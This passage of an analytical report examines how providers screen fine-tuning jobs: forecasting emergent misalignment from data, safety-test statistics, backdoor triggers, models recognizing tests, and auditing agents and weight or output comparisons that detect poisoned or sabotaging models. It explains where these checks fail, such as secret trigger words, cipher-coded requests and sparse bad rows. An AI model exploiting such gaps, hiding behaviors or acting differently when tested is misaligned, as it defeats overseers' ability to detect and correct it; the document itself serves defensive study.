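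On this view, a screen has to assess what kind of speaker would write these answers, which is harder than checking them for banned topics. Data without flaws can also have this effect. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for birds, which no sensible moderation policy would flag, and the model began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century.

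Still, many datasets that cause emergent misalignment contain errors that a capable reader can find, such as bad advice or faulty code. Screening by an AI reader is therefore more promising for these datasets than for a general instruction dataset in which every answer is fine.

### Forecasting misbehavior before training

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) is the largest test of this idea so far. It presents a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions, each asking whether tuning a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase a given kind of misbehavior. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, including deception, sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong) and reward hacking.

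The team wrote ten of the datasets to teach a particular failure mode in a particular field, and kept only examples that got past an automated safety monitor. Six more contain ordinary questions and answers on subjects such as astronomy and law. The other 16 draw on two real collections of training conversations. Some of these 16 datasets are clean, and in the rest bad examples make up 10%, 25% or 50% of the rows.

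To get the right answers to the forecasting questions, the team trained the models and gave them multiple-choice tests, with 200 questions for each failure mode. Exactly one of the four options in each question was misaligned. In a question on sycophancy, a user says that putting all their savings into high-risk investments is a bold and smart move, and the misaligned option is to agree enthusiastically. Each model answered every question 20 times. If it picked the misaligned option 3 times before tuning and 9 times after, its rate on that question rose from 15% to 45%. The team counted a failure mode as having emerged if the average increase was statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model.

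For the final test, the team set aside the five most capable models, including GPT-4.1, and some of the datasets. This gave 426 questions about models and data the team had not used to build the forecaster. The failure mode emerged in about 22% of them.

The results below use AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. Lower Brier scores are better, and a 70% forecast for something that happens scores 0.09. Inkling is an open-weight model from Thinking Machines.

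| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The target model, forecasting its own behavior | 0.448 | – |
| 17 prompted frontier models | 0.48 to 0.65 | – |
| Inkling, without special training | 0.553 | 0.190 |
| Inkling, trained on the outcomes of earlier jobs | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the team's four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| The team's own forecaster | 0.801 | 0.134 |

Frontier models (the most capable available) are thus poor forecasters when simply shown 100 rows and asked for a probability. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 0.653. On a version of the test in which half the answers were yes, Claude Fable 5 got 51.0% right and GPT-5.6 Sol 48.8%, about as good as a coin toss. A rule requiring providers to "have an AI review the data" could easily result in a check this weak.

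The team's forecaster breaks the problem into four signals, all available before training:

- how often the failure mode emerged in earlier training runs, since some emerge far more readily than others
- how coherently the dataset pushes a model toward that failure mode
- how broadly the dataset pushes a model toward misbehavior of any kind
- how often the base model already picks the misaligned option

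The signals for coherence and breadth require reading the data, so GPT-5 audits it. It samples 100 to 200 of the 1,000 rows, can search the rest, and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns and how common they are. A model then uses the report to rate how coherent and deliberate the push toward each failure mode is, and the team averages five such ratings. The highest rating across all the failure modes is the measure of breadth.

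A logistic regression turns the four signals into a forecast. It multiplies each signal by a weight, adds the results to get a total z, and converts z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A total of 0 gives 50%, and a total of 2 gives 88%. The team set the weights using the outcomes for the weaker models.

Breadth accounts for nearly all of the forecaster's predictive power. It had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failure modes that emerged, which fits the idea that bad data strengthens a generally bad character. The base model's rate was little use by itself, with an AUROC of 0.410. So the forecaster is better at spotting datasets that corrupt a model in general than at predicting how the model will go wrong. That may be enough for a provider deciding whether to run a job. Chen and colleagues also found that the choice of dataset affected the outcomes more than the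 choice of model or failure mode, which is encouraging for data screening.

The Brier scores are less impressive than the AUROCs. Predicting 22% for every question would score about 0.17. GPT-5.6 Sol with the four signals did worse, even though it ranked the cases well. The team's own forecaster did better, at 0.134, and its probabilities roughly matched how often failures occurred.

It would still make many mistakes if a provider used it to decide which jobs to accept. It got 69.7% right on the test with equal numbers of yes and no answers. If it is equally accurate on both, then out of 1,000 questions with the original 22% rate, it would catch about 153 of the 220 real increases and raise about 236 false alarms, so about six in ten of its warnings would be wrong. A provider could reasonably use such warnings to pick jobs for closer inspection, but rejecting customers on this basis alone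 would be hard to defend.

The result partly answers the objection that screens only catch what their designers have already seen, because the forecaster was well above chance on new models and new datasets together. The AUROC stayed near 0.80 when the team drew the split at random instead of by capability. But the new datasets, like the old ones, had about 1,000 rows each and were used for supervised fine-tuning, and none of the datasets was designed to fool this forecaster. Bad rows made up at least 10% of each mixed dataset, so an auditor that read 100 random rows would see about ten or more. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about files in which 1% of rows are bad, because a sample of that size often contains none of them.

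### Using forecasts to clean a dataset

A provider could also use the signals to remove bad rows and train on the rest, which would be gentler on customers than rejecting the file. Chen and colleagues tested this on a mixture of 500 harmless rows, 250 with sycophantic business advice and 250 with coding answers that were deliberately worse than the model could produce. An AI classifier picked out the bad rows more accurately with the forecaster's signals than without them. It also found bad rows that OpenAI's fine-tuning filter had missed.

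The team then cleaned 1,000 rows from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations, all of which had passed content moderation. They tuned four models on the cleaned data and measured misalignment with the multiple-choice tests. In all four models, misalignment rose least after tuning on data cleaned using the forecasts, although for one of them a classifier without the signals did equally well. Results were mixed when compared with deleting the same number of rows at random, so some of the benefit may not have depended much on which rows the screen chose.

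Multiple-choice tests also only approximate how a model behaves in conversation, so the team tested versions of GPT-4.1 with Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool in which an AI holds long conversations with a model and looks for bad behavior. Training on the full UltraChat sample raised the misalignment score by 0.13, compared with 0.09 after forecast-based cleaning. However, the margins of error overlapped, and the improvement appeared only in the longest conversations, which ran to 30 turns.

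Chen and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The forecaster makes predictions about whole datasets, while the cleaning acts on single rows, and it was trained on multiple-choice results, which may not carry over to open conversation. Both matter for a regulator setting a performance standard for data screens. If the official measure were a multiple-choice score, a provider could buy a screen that improves the score but does little for the people who talk to the tuned model.

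## Testing the tuned model

If a provider cannot tell from a training file how a model will change, it can train the model and test it. Testing comes later than data screening, but it lets the provider observe the model's behavior instead of predicting it. A test can also catch the effects of a badly chosen grader, or of ordinary data that weakens refusals, even if nothing in the file looks suspicious. The value of a pass depends on what the provider asks, how many questions it asks, and whether the model behaves the same way outside the test.

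### How Microsoft and OpenAI test

When training ends, Microsoft's service simulates a conversation with the tuned model and looks for the same four kinds of harm that it screens for in training data. If harmful answers exceed what Microsoft calls an acceptable rate, the customer cannot deploy the model. As with a rejected file, the customer learns which categories failed and pays nothing.

The check uses the safety metrics built into Microsoft's Azure cloud, presumably the same ones customers can run on their own applications. According to Microsoft's transparency note on those evaluations, one copy of GPT-4o plays a hostile user and tries to provoke harmful answers, and another grades each answer's severity as very low, low, medium or high. The "defect rate" is the share of answers above a chosen severity. Suppose a model gives 200 answers, of which six are medium and two are high. Its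 defect rate is 4% if medium answers count as defects and 1% if only high ones do, so a limit on the rate means little unless the severity cut-off is also given.

According to the note, these evaluations work best in English, and their coverage of hate leaves out disability, sexuality and religion. In Microsoft's tests, the grader often agreed with human labelers on sexual content and self-harm, but less often on violence and hate. Microsoft tells customers to have a person review the results before deploying anything, but its own check of tuned models runs automatically, and its guide doesn't mention human review.

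OpenAI's 13 categories are broader. They include illicit advice, propaganda and sensitive data as well as violence, hate, sex and self-harm, and each has its own pass threshold. In a GPT-4o-mini job log that Fraser and colleagues published in 2025, training took 42 minutes, and OpenAI then tested the model for 13 minutes before enabling it.

Neither company's guide gives the test questions, the number of questions or the failure rate the company accepts. Keeping the questions secret makes sense, because a customer who knew them could train a model to refuse only those. Publishing the number of questions and the accepted failure rate would give away much less, and without them outsiders cannot work out how often the checks go wrong. Microsoft logs only whether a model was deployable, so even Microsoft may be unable to tell later whether a model passed easily or barely.

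### What a pass can establish

Suppose a provider sends a tuned model 330 harmful prompts and the model refuses them all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^330, the same formula as for sampling rows. That chance is about 5% when p is 0.9%, so the provider can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.9%, but it cannot rule out a rate of 0.5%. For n prompts without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

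| Prompts, all refused | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 330 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a provider spread 330 prompts evenly over 13 categories, each would have about 25, so a perfect score would still be consistent with a failure rate of 11% in any one category. Even a 0.9% failure rate can be a lot for a busy model, since it means 900 harmful answers to 100,000 such requests.

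Most tuned models will fail on a few prompts, so a provider needs a failure limit above zero. With a limit of 5% and 330 prompts, the provider blocks any model that fails 17 or more. A model with a true failure rate of 4% should pass, and it will fail about 13 prompts on average, but about one time in six it will fail 17 or more by chance.

| True failure rate | Chance that a 5% limit blocks the model (330 prompts) |
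|---|---|
| 3% | 2% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5% | 48% |
| 6% | 77% |
| 8% | 98% |

The test also passes 23% of models with a true rate of 6%. With 3,300 prompts, fewer than 1% of models with a true rate of 4% would fail, and fewer than 1% of those at 6% would pass. A rule that sets a pass mark therefore also has to set the number of prompts, or a provider could meet it with a test too short to tell good models from bad ones.

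Splitting the test into categories increases the number of false alarms. Suppose each of 13 categories has 330 prompts and a 5% limit, and a model's true rate is 4% in every category. If the results are independent, the model has a 92% chance of failing at least one category. A provider can avoid this with looser limits or longer tests. OpenAI's thresholds may well allow for it, but outsiders cannot check.

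Grading errors also shift the measured rate of harmful answers. If a grader catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, a model with a true rate of 4% will appear to have a rate of about 5.5%. Testing more prompts makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

### A fixed limit or a limit on change

A provider could instead compare the tuned model with its base model and block the tuned model if its failure rate has risen too far. Suppose one customer's job raises a model's failure rate from 1% to 4%, while another job lowers a different model's rate from 6% to 5.5%. A fixed limit of 5% would pass the first model, which got worse, and block the second, which improved. A limit of two percentage points above the base model's rate would block the first and pass the second.

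The fixed limit is closer to what users need, because a harmful answer does the same damage whatever the base model would have said. The limit on change is more useful for assigning responsibility. If Microsoft tunes a model that another company built, the change in the rate of harmful answers shows the effect of the customer's data, since the builder is responsible for the rate before tuning.

A change is harder to measure than a rate, because chance affects both the tuned model's score and the base model's. If both models have a true rate of 4% and each answers 330 prompts, the tuned model will score more than two percentage points worse about one time in ten. The provider can cut that chance to less than one in 20 by testing the base model thoroughly once and reusing the result for every job.

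A limit on change should always apply to the total change from the original base model, because customers can tune an already tuned model. If the provider compared each new model only with the previous one, five tuning jobs could add ten points without breaking a two-point limit. A provider could reasonably block models that exceed a fixed limit and use the change from the base model to decide which ones need a longer test.

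### How much scores vary

A model's failure rate depends on how the provider trains and runs it, although the calculations so far assume a single true rate. Fraser and colleagues, at Canada's National Research Council, measured how much these details matter. They tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on everyday instructions and answers from the Dolly and Alpaca datasets. Each set had 14,624 examples and no safety-related questions.

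The team trained each of the four combinations of model and dataset five times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. They saved a checkpoint after each of a run's five passes through the data, which gave 100 checkpoints. Another 50 came from an experiment in which they trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions.

The team tested the checkpoints on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 requests that a safe model should refuse, ten in each of 44 categories. A grader model classified each answer by whether it gave substantial help, and the score was the share of requests that the tuned model fulfilled. In earlier work, the grader's agreement with human annotators, corrected for chance, was 81% (Cohen's kappa).

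Tuning on the everyday data raised the score substantially in every combination, but the size of the increase varied. The widest of the many spreads between seeds was for Llama after four passes through Dolly, which scored from 0.73 to 0.82 across five seeds. If those five models had been equally harmful, chance in a test of 440 prompts would typically have spread their scores over no more than about 0.05. Chance is more likely to produce a wide spread when there are many to choose from, but this one suggests that the seed also affected how harmful the models were.

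Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, from zero to 0.7 made Llama more harmful on average but made no clear difference for Mistral. Llama's ranges at the two temperatures overlapped so much that a tester with a single tuned model might have concluded the opposite. Longer training either raised the score further or left it at its elevated level.

When Llama was trained on its own answers instead of human-written ones, its harmfulness score rose much less, and after one pass through the Dolly questions the model was slightly safer than before. Most of the loss of safety therefore seems to come from new content in the answers rather than from fine-tuning itself.

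A pass applies only to the weights that were tested, not to the dataset used to train them. If a customer trains on the same file again with a new random seed, the provider has to test the new model. It also has to test every checkpoint the customer can use, at the temperatures the customer can choose. Testing only at temperature zero would take less computation and be easier to repeat, but it could make a model look safer than it is in use.

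Fraser and colleagues also show that counting refusals can miss large differences in how toxic the answers are. They asked tuned versions of Llama and Mistral for insults to use on a mother-in-law at Easter dinner. Llama produced a bland remark about the economy, which scored 0.04 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1. Mistral wrote a list of abusive insults, which scored 0.90. The grader counted both as fulfilled requests.

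The team repeated part of the work with GPT-4o-mini on OpenAI's service and got a different result. The tuned models were less harmful on average than the base model, which the team takes as a sign that OpenAI had built in safeguards. Scores still varied widely between seeds, and one tuned model wrote a death threat, which the base model had not done. OpenAI also flagged the team's account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of the test questions, and the team had to drop ten of them. An outside tester would need an exemption from the provider's usage rules to avoid this.

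### What fixed questions miss

Even a long test with a perfect grader covers only the harms its designers thought of. Microsoft's four categories include no test for insecure code, bad financial advice or flattery. OpenAI's "advice" category might cover some of these, but its description mentions only advice that violates OpenAI's policies. A model with emergent misalignment could pass if its misbehavior fell outside the tested categories.

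OpenAI's research suggests that a standard kind of safety test is a poor predictor of how models behave in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. OpenAI's usual test consists of real prompts that earlier models had handled badly. When a kind of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, this test predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

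The team instead replayed real conversations with the previous model, cutting each one off after a user's message and having the new model write the next answer. Grading those answers predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, but the method also made large errors. For calculator hacking, a kind of reward hacking, it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model.

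Replaying past conversations could suit a customer that has used the base model for months and wants to tune it for the same job. A new product has no past conversations, but Williams and colleagues found that public chat data still gave useful, if weaker, predictions. But ordinary traffic is a poor way to find rare behavior. If a behavior occurs in 35.2 of every 100,000 conversations, a test of 330 typical conversations has only an 11% chance of including a single case.

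#### Behavior that needs a trigger

Conditional behavior, which a model shows only on particular inputs, is harder still to catch. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned four open models to give toxic answers whenever a prompt contained the word "SolidGoldMagikarp". The attack worked at least 99.7% of the time when the word was present, while the models gave toxic answers to at most 0.5% of prompts without it. A tester who didn't know the word and allowed toxic answers to up to 5% of prompts would almost certainly pass these models.

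A model may also misbehave only on an ordinary subject. If that subject comes up in one prompt in 1,000, a random set of 330 prompts has a 72% chance of missing it. Testing more prompts helps catch a subject like this, but hardly helps catch a secret word.

#### Models that recognize a test

A model may also notice that it is in a test and behave differently. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They showed each model records of 413 tests and 333 real interactions and asked whether each record came from a test. AUROCs ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each closed model family, newer models did better than older ones.

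Testers cannot rely on a model to mention unprompted that it might be in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites UK AI Security Institute measurements of two versions of Claude. When asked afterward, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%.

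It is less clear how often recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. In some experiments, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly. In others, on open reasoning models, doing so had little or no effect. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also finds that open models' ability to detect a test can diverge substantially from their tendency to change behavior in response. A model that detects tests with an AUROC of 0.89 could therefore treat them differently, but may not.

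Fine-tuning may affect a model's ability to recognize when it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares successive versions of Olmo, an open model, and finds that this awareness grew during supervised fine-tuning and then stayed stable. That fine-tuning was part of the developer's own training, and a customer's short fine-tuning job may have less effect.

For now, the problem is probably smaller for tuned closed models than for the newest systems, because customers mostly tune older or smaller models. It is likely to grow as newer models become available for tuning. More realistic tests should help, since Williams and colleagues found that models suspected a test about as rarely in replayed conversations as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests.

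### Searching for hidden behavior

A tester can investigate a model and follow up on odd answers instead of asking fixed questions. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an AI agent does this. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. They taught each behavior with either sample conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, for a total of 56 models.

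The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model by current standards. It questioned each model until it had written about 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. A run succeeded if any guess was right, and the team did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool set.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many varied openings, had the target continue them as plain text, and gave the agent all the results. Tools that read the target's activations helped on some models but did worse overall than the best tools that used only text. Petri, the Anthropic auditing tool, lowered the success rate to 30.9% with its default scenarios, partly because the agent followed Petri's leads instead of exploring on its own.

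An investigator can uncover a condition that fixed questions would miss. For example, some of the models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely noticed this in ordinary chat. Another tool had the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI labs. With this tool, it found the behavior in 29 of 32 runs on the models with the weaker training against confession.

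Models trained on sample conversations, which are what customers normally upload, were harder to investigate than models trained on documents. On the conversation-trained models that also had the stronger training against confession, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

A stronger investigator might do much better, but Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviors implanted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. For a provider, the lack of a false positive rate is a bigger gap. Every model in the benchmark has a hidden behavior and the agent always makes ten guesses, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model.

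### Comparing the tuned model with its base

Unlike an ordinary investigator, a provider has the model as it was before tuning. Comparing it with the tuned model narrows the search to what the tuning job changed. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) compares what the two models write, while TRACE, a method from Bao and colleagues, compares their weights. The table shows what a tester needs for each method.

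| Method | From the tuned and base models | Other material |
|---|---|---|
| Localize-and-Detect (Sun and colleagues) | Answers, and probabilities of the five likeliest next tokens | A list of tasks that includes the affected one |
| TRACE (Bao and colleagues) | Weights | About 12 to 24 reference models for each base model |

#### Comparing outputs

Localize-and-Detect looks for a model that inserts particular content whenever it does a particular task. A poisoned model might, for example, mention Guatemala in every short poem it writes. No secret word triggers the behavior, and the tester knows neither the task nor the content.

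The method begins with a list of 141 tasks and up to 30 prompts for each. The base model writes a short continuation of every prompt. Both models then read the same text, and the tester records the probability that each assigns to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If the base model's probabilities are p and the tuned model's are q, the tester takes their average, m, and calculates the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

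½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m)

Suppose only two words are possible. The base model assigns them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the tuned model assigns them 50% each. The averages across the two models are 70% and 30%, and the divergence is about 0.10. Identical predictions would give 0, and predictions with no overlap would give about 0.69. The tester averages the divergence over each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest scores.

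Harmless fine-tuning also changes predictions, so a high score alone is weak evidence of harmful tuning. For each of the three tasks, the tester therefore collects 90 answers from each model and looks for strings of up to six words that recur in the tuned model's answers but never appear in the base model's. If such a string appears in at least 60% of the tuned model's answers, the method flags the tuned model.

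Sun and colleagues tried this on 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each trained on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The method identified the right task for 56 of them. This understates its value because the poisoning had worked poorly in about half of the models. Among the 53 models that produced the planted content at least 60% of the time, it identified the right task for 45. It also wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

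The false alarm among those clean models came from one that had learned to write "make sure" in its summaries. This matters for a fine-tuning service because a customer may want this kind of repetition, such as a chatbot that uses a catchphrase, and the method cannot tell a catchphrase from planted content. A person would have to look at the flagged string, though that should be quick.

The list of tasks matters even more. When the team removed the affected task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. It also did worse when the ordinary training data covered more tasks on the list, since each of them changed the model's predictions too. With 20 such tasks, it named the right task for eight of 12 models, but with 40 or 100 it did so for at most two. Keeping ten tasks instead of three brought this back to eight, at 3.3 times the cost of generating the answers.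 A provider could make a better list by looking at the customer's data, which a tester with access only to the models cannot do.

#### Comparing weights

TRACE tests the tuned model without running it. It subtracts the base model's weights from the tuned model's and compares the resulting changes with those in models whose training the tester knows. Some of these reference models learned only to comply with harmful requests, while others learned only to refuse them or to do ordinary tasks such as math and coding.

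The tester averages the changes within each group and combines the two harmless groups into one reference. The tester then finds the mixture of the harmful and harmless references that best matches the unknown model. If the best match uses 0.3 of the harmful reference and 0.9 of the harmless one, the score is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 0.25. A higher score means the training looks more like training on harmful compliance.

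Bao and colleagues tuned 760 models from four open base models, varying the share of harmful examples in the training data from 0% to 100%. The scores ranked the models almost exactly by that share, with rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992, where 1 means the same order. Even when only 5% of examples were harmful, the method distinguished those models from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.995. It also distinguished models that had learned to comply with harmful requests from models that had learned to refuse the same requests, so it wasn't just detecting harmful subjects.

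Attacks designed to elicit harmful answers also tended to succeed more often on models with higher scores. Across 300 models, the correlations were between 0.72 and 0.93, depending on the base model. But a provider cannot use one cut-off for every model, because the range of scores differs between base models and shifts with the training settings. It would need to set a cut-off for each base model it offers, and train new reference models whenever it adds a base model.

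TRACE also recognizes only the kinds of training that its reference models represent. On the models that responded to "SolidGoldMagikarp", its AUROC was 0.232, well below chance, which means it tended to rate the backdoored models as less harmful than clean ones. Adding reference models with the same kind of backdoor raised the AUROC to 0.721, which is still too low for blocking jobs automatically. Bao and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, so the results may not carry over to a model that learned from a customer's grader.

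## Checking the data and the model together

A provider has both the customer's training file and the tuned model, so it can use each to check the other. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) gives the most direct comparison so far of evidence from the data, evidence from the model, and the two together.

### One auditor with different tools

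The team assembled 13 tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, all trained through OpenAI's service. Eight were harmful and reproduced attacks from earlier research. The other five were trained on harmless data: two general collections of questions and answers (Alpaca and HelpSteer), facts about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code labeled as teaching material. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged no rows in most of the harmful files, but flagged about 11% of the rows in HelpSteer.

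The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, working as an agent. It investigated each job for as long as it wanted and then gave a risk score from 0 to 10. The team varied which of these tools it could use:

- reading rows of the training data
- a summary of the whole file, in which a smaller model picks out suspicious rows
- asking the base model and the tuned model the same question
- a standard benchmark of 330 harmful requests
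- an adapted benchmark, in which the auditor can change the wording of the requests or the instructions that come with them
- writing and running code

The auditor examined every model 20 times with each set of tools, so each set was used in 160 audits of harmful models and 100 audits of harmless ones. The table gives the share of harmful-model audits the auditor flagged when the cut-off allowed false alarms in 0%, 1% or 5% of harmless-model audits.

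| Tools | 0% false alarms | 1% | 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Data, questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Data, questions, standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Data, questions, summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Data, questions, adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
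| Data, questions, adapted benchmark, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| Data, questions, adapted benchmark, summary, code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

An auditor that could only question the models did little better than chance. The auditor ranked the jobs better with only the data than with only the benchmark, although the difference at a 1% false positive rate was six audits out of 160. With every tool, it flagged 56.2% of harmful audits at the same false positive rate. On a service where 10 of 1,000 jobs are harmful, it would catch five or six of them and also flag about ten harmless jobs, so roughly a third of the jobs it flagged would be harmful.

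### How the data guides the questions

Most of the harmful models behaved normally unless a request met some condition. One of them gave harmful answers to 0.67% of the benchmark's requests, which the auditor attributed to normal variation. But the auditor had become suspicious of an unusual instruction in the training file, and when it ran the benchmark again with that instruction, the rate rose to 31.33%.

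Two other models gave harmful answers to requests written in a code. The auditor worked out the code from the training data, wrote a harmful request in it and decoded the reply. A tester without that data would have had to guess the code. In one published example, the tuned model answered such a request, while the base model gave only a confused reply.

The summary tool helped with a file in which only 1% of rows were bad. An auditor reading a few rows at a time tended to miss them, as expected with such small samples. The hardest case was a file whose contents showed no sign of the problem. In one published audit, the model trained on it did slightly better on the standard benchmark than its base model, and the auditor gave it a 6, below the team's cut-off of 9 for the full set of tools.

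The auditor can also find a problem and still score it too low. In one report, it correctly described the security holes that the model tuned on insecure code wrote into its programs, but gave the model an 8. That audit would count as a miss. A provider that used the score only to block jobs would lose the description of the security holes, which a person would see by reading the report.

### Why more tools did not always help

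Letting the auditor question the model as well as read the data lowered the AUROC from 0.849 to 0.788, and giving it the full set of tools also produced a lower AUROC than the data alone. One reason is that a better-equipped auditor finds more wrong with harmless models. In one audit, the auditor used a simple cipher to ask for ways to destroy property. The base model decoded the request and refused, but the model tuned on Alpaca wrote a list. The Kashmiri model also sometimes failed to refuse, though its answers were not very coherent or useful.

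Whether these are false alarms depends on the purpose of the rule. Egler and colleagues counted the Alpaca model as harmless because nobody had tried to corrupt it. Flagging it is a mistake if the rule is meant to catch malicious customers, but the auditor was right if the rule is meant to stop providers from releasing models that are less safe than their base models. A regulator would have to decide on the rule's purpose before setting a false positive rate.

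Other research suggests that agents also use extra tools badly. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator a tool that has a model continue plain text, but the investigator never used it in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When the investigator read summaries from Petri, the auditing tool, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did without them. In another case, a tool pointed to the format of programming contest problems, which was directly relevant to the hidden behavior, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that Petri's auditor sometimes drew out less bad behavior when given a codebase, and that giving it transcripts of the target's past behavior had no convincing benefit.

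Part of the pattern in the table is probably chance. Without the code tool, detection drops from 56.2% to 4.2% at a 1% false positive rate but hardly changes at 5%, and the AUROC is the same. Running code seems unlikely to matter so much at one cut-off and so little at the other. More likely, a few harmless audits happened to get very high scores without the tool but not with it.

### How much rests on one false alarm

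With 100 harmless audits, a 1% false positive rate means one false alarm. In the setting with all the tools, one harmless audit and 90 harmful ones scored 9 or more. Raising the cut-off to 10 removes the false alarm, but only ten harmful audits scored that high, so detection falls to 6.2%. If one more harmless audit had scored 9, the false positive rate at a cut-off of 9 would have been 2%, and the headline result would have been much lower.

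One alarm in 100 audits would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 5% even if the audits were independent, and they were not, because each of the five models was audited 20 times. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how the auditor would treat the variety of harmless jobs on a real service. The protein model got high scores because the auditor judged that it was giving false medical information, and other specialized jobs could cause problems that a test of five models would miss.

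The detection rates also apply only to these eight attacks, which are harder to catch than a file of openly harmful answers, so the auditor may do better on easier jobs. On the other hand, all eight came from published work, and Egler and colleagues suspect that the auditor's training data included material on "sleeper agents", which may have helped it recognize backdoors. The study used only models made with supervised fine-tuning, so it didn't test whether an auditor can read a customer's grader.

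Most of the results also come from one auditor. Using both the training data and questions to the model, OpenAI's o3 flagged 16.6% of audits of harmful models at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 20.3% for Sonnet 4. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model, gave harmless jobs suitably low scores but was poor at eliciting harmful behavior from harmful models.

Repeating the audit helped more than changing the model. In another experiment, ten auditors examined each job using the data and questions, and another agent read their reports, investigated further and gave the final score. This agent flagged harmful jobs in 49.4% of audits with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single auditor with the same tools. A single auditor may fixate on a few rows, while an agent that reads ten reports can notice when one differs from the others. The provider pays for 11 audits instead of one, but this seems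 a better use of money than giving one auditor more tools.

### Related tests in 2026

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication with 2026 models, but several studies overlap with the original test. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged every sample from two of the attacks that Egler and colleagues used, but at most 8% of samples from newer attacks. Stronger auditors may therefore have learned to catch some of the original attacks without improving much on attacks they have not seen.

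In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried another approach to models that answer harmful requests in code. They trained hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B with known behaviors, then trained a small add-on that makes such models describe what they have learned. They attached it to nine models that answer in code and summarized the models' descriptions as five guesses. The right behavior was among the guesses in 57.8% of runs, and at least once for seven of the nine models. The method does not use the customer's data. However, all nine models were harmful, so the test gives no false positive rate, and a provider would need to train a new add-on for each base model.

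*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller test in which a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The sabotaging models had not learned to hide their behavior, so this task was easier than most of those in the 2025 experiment.

### The arithmetic of two checks

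A provider could also run a data screen and a model test separately and block any job that either one flags. Suppose each catches 40% of harmful jobs. If their misses are independent, both miss a job with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so together they catch 64%. The combined rate could range from 40%, if they catch exactly the same jobs, to 80%, if they never catch the same job. A provider could instead block only the jobs that both checks flag.

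| Overlap between the checks | Block if either flags | Block only if both flag |
|---|---|---|
| They catch the same jobs | 40% | 40% |
| Their misses are independent | 64% | 16% |
| They never catch the same job | 80% | 0% |

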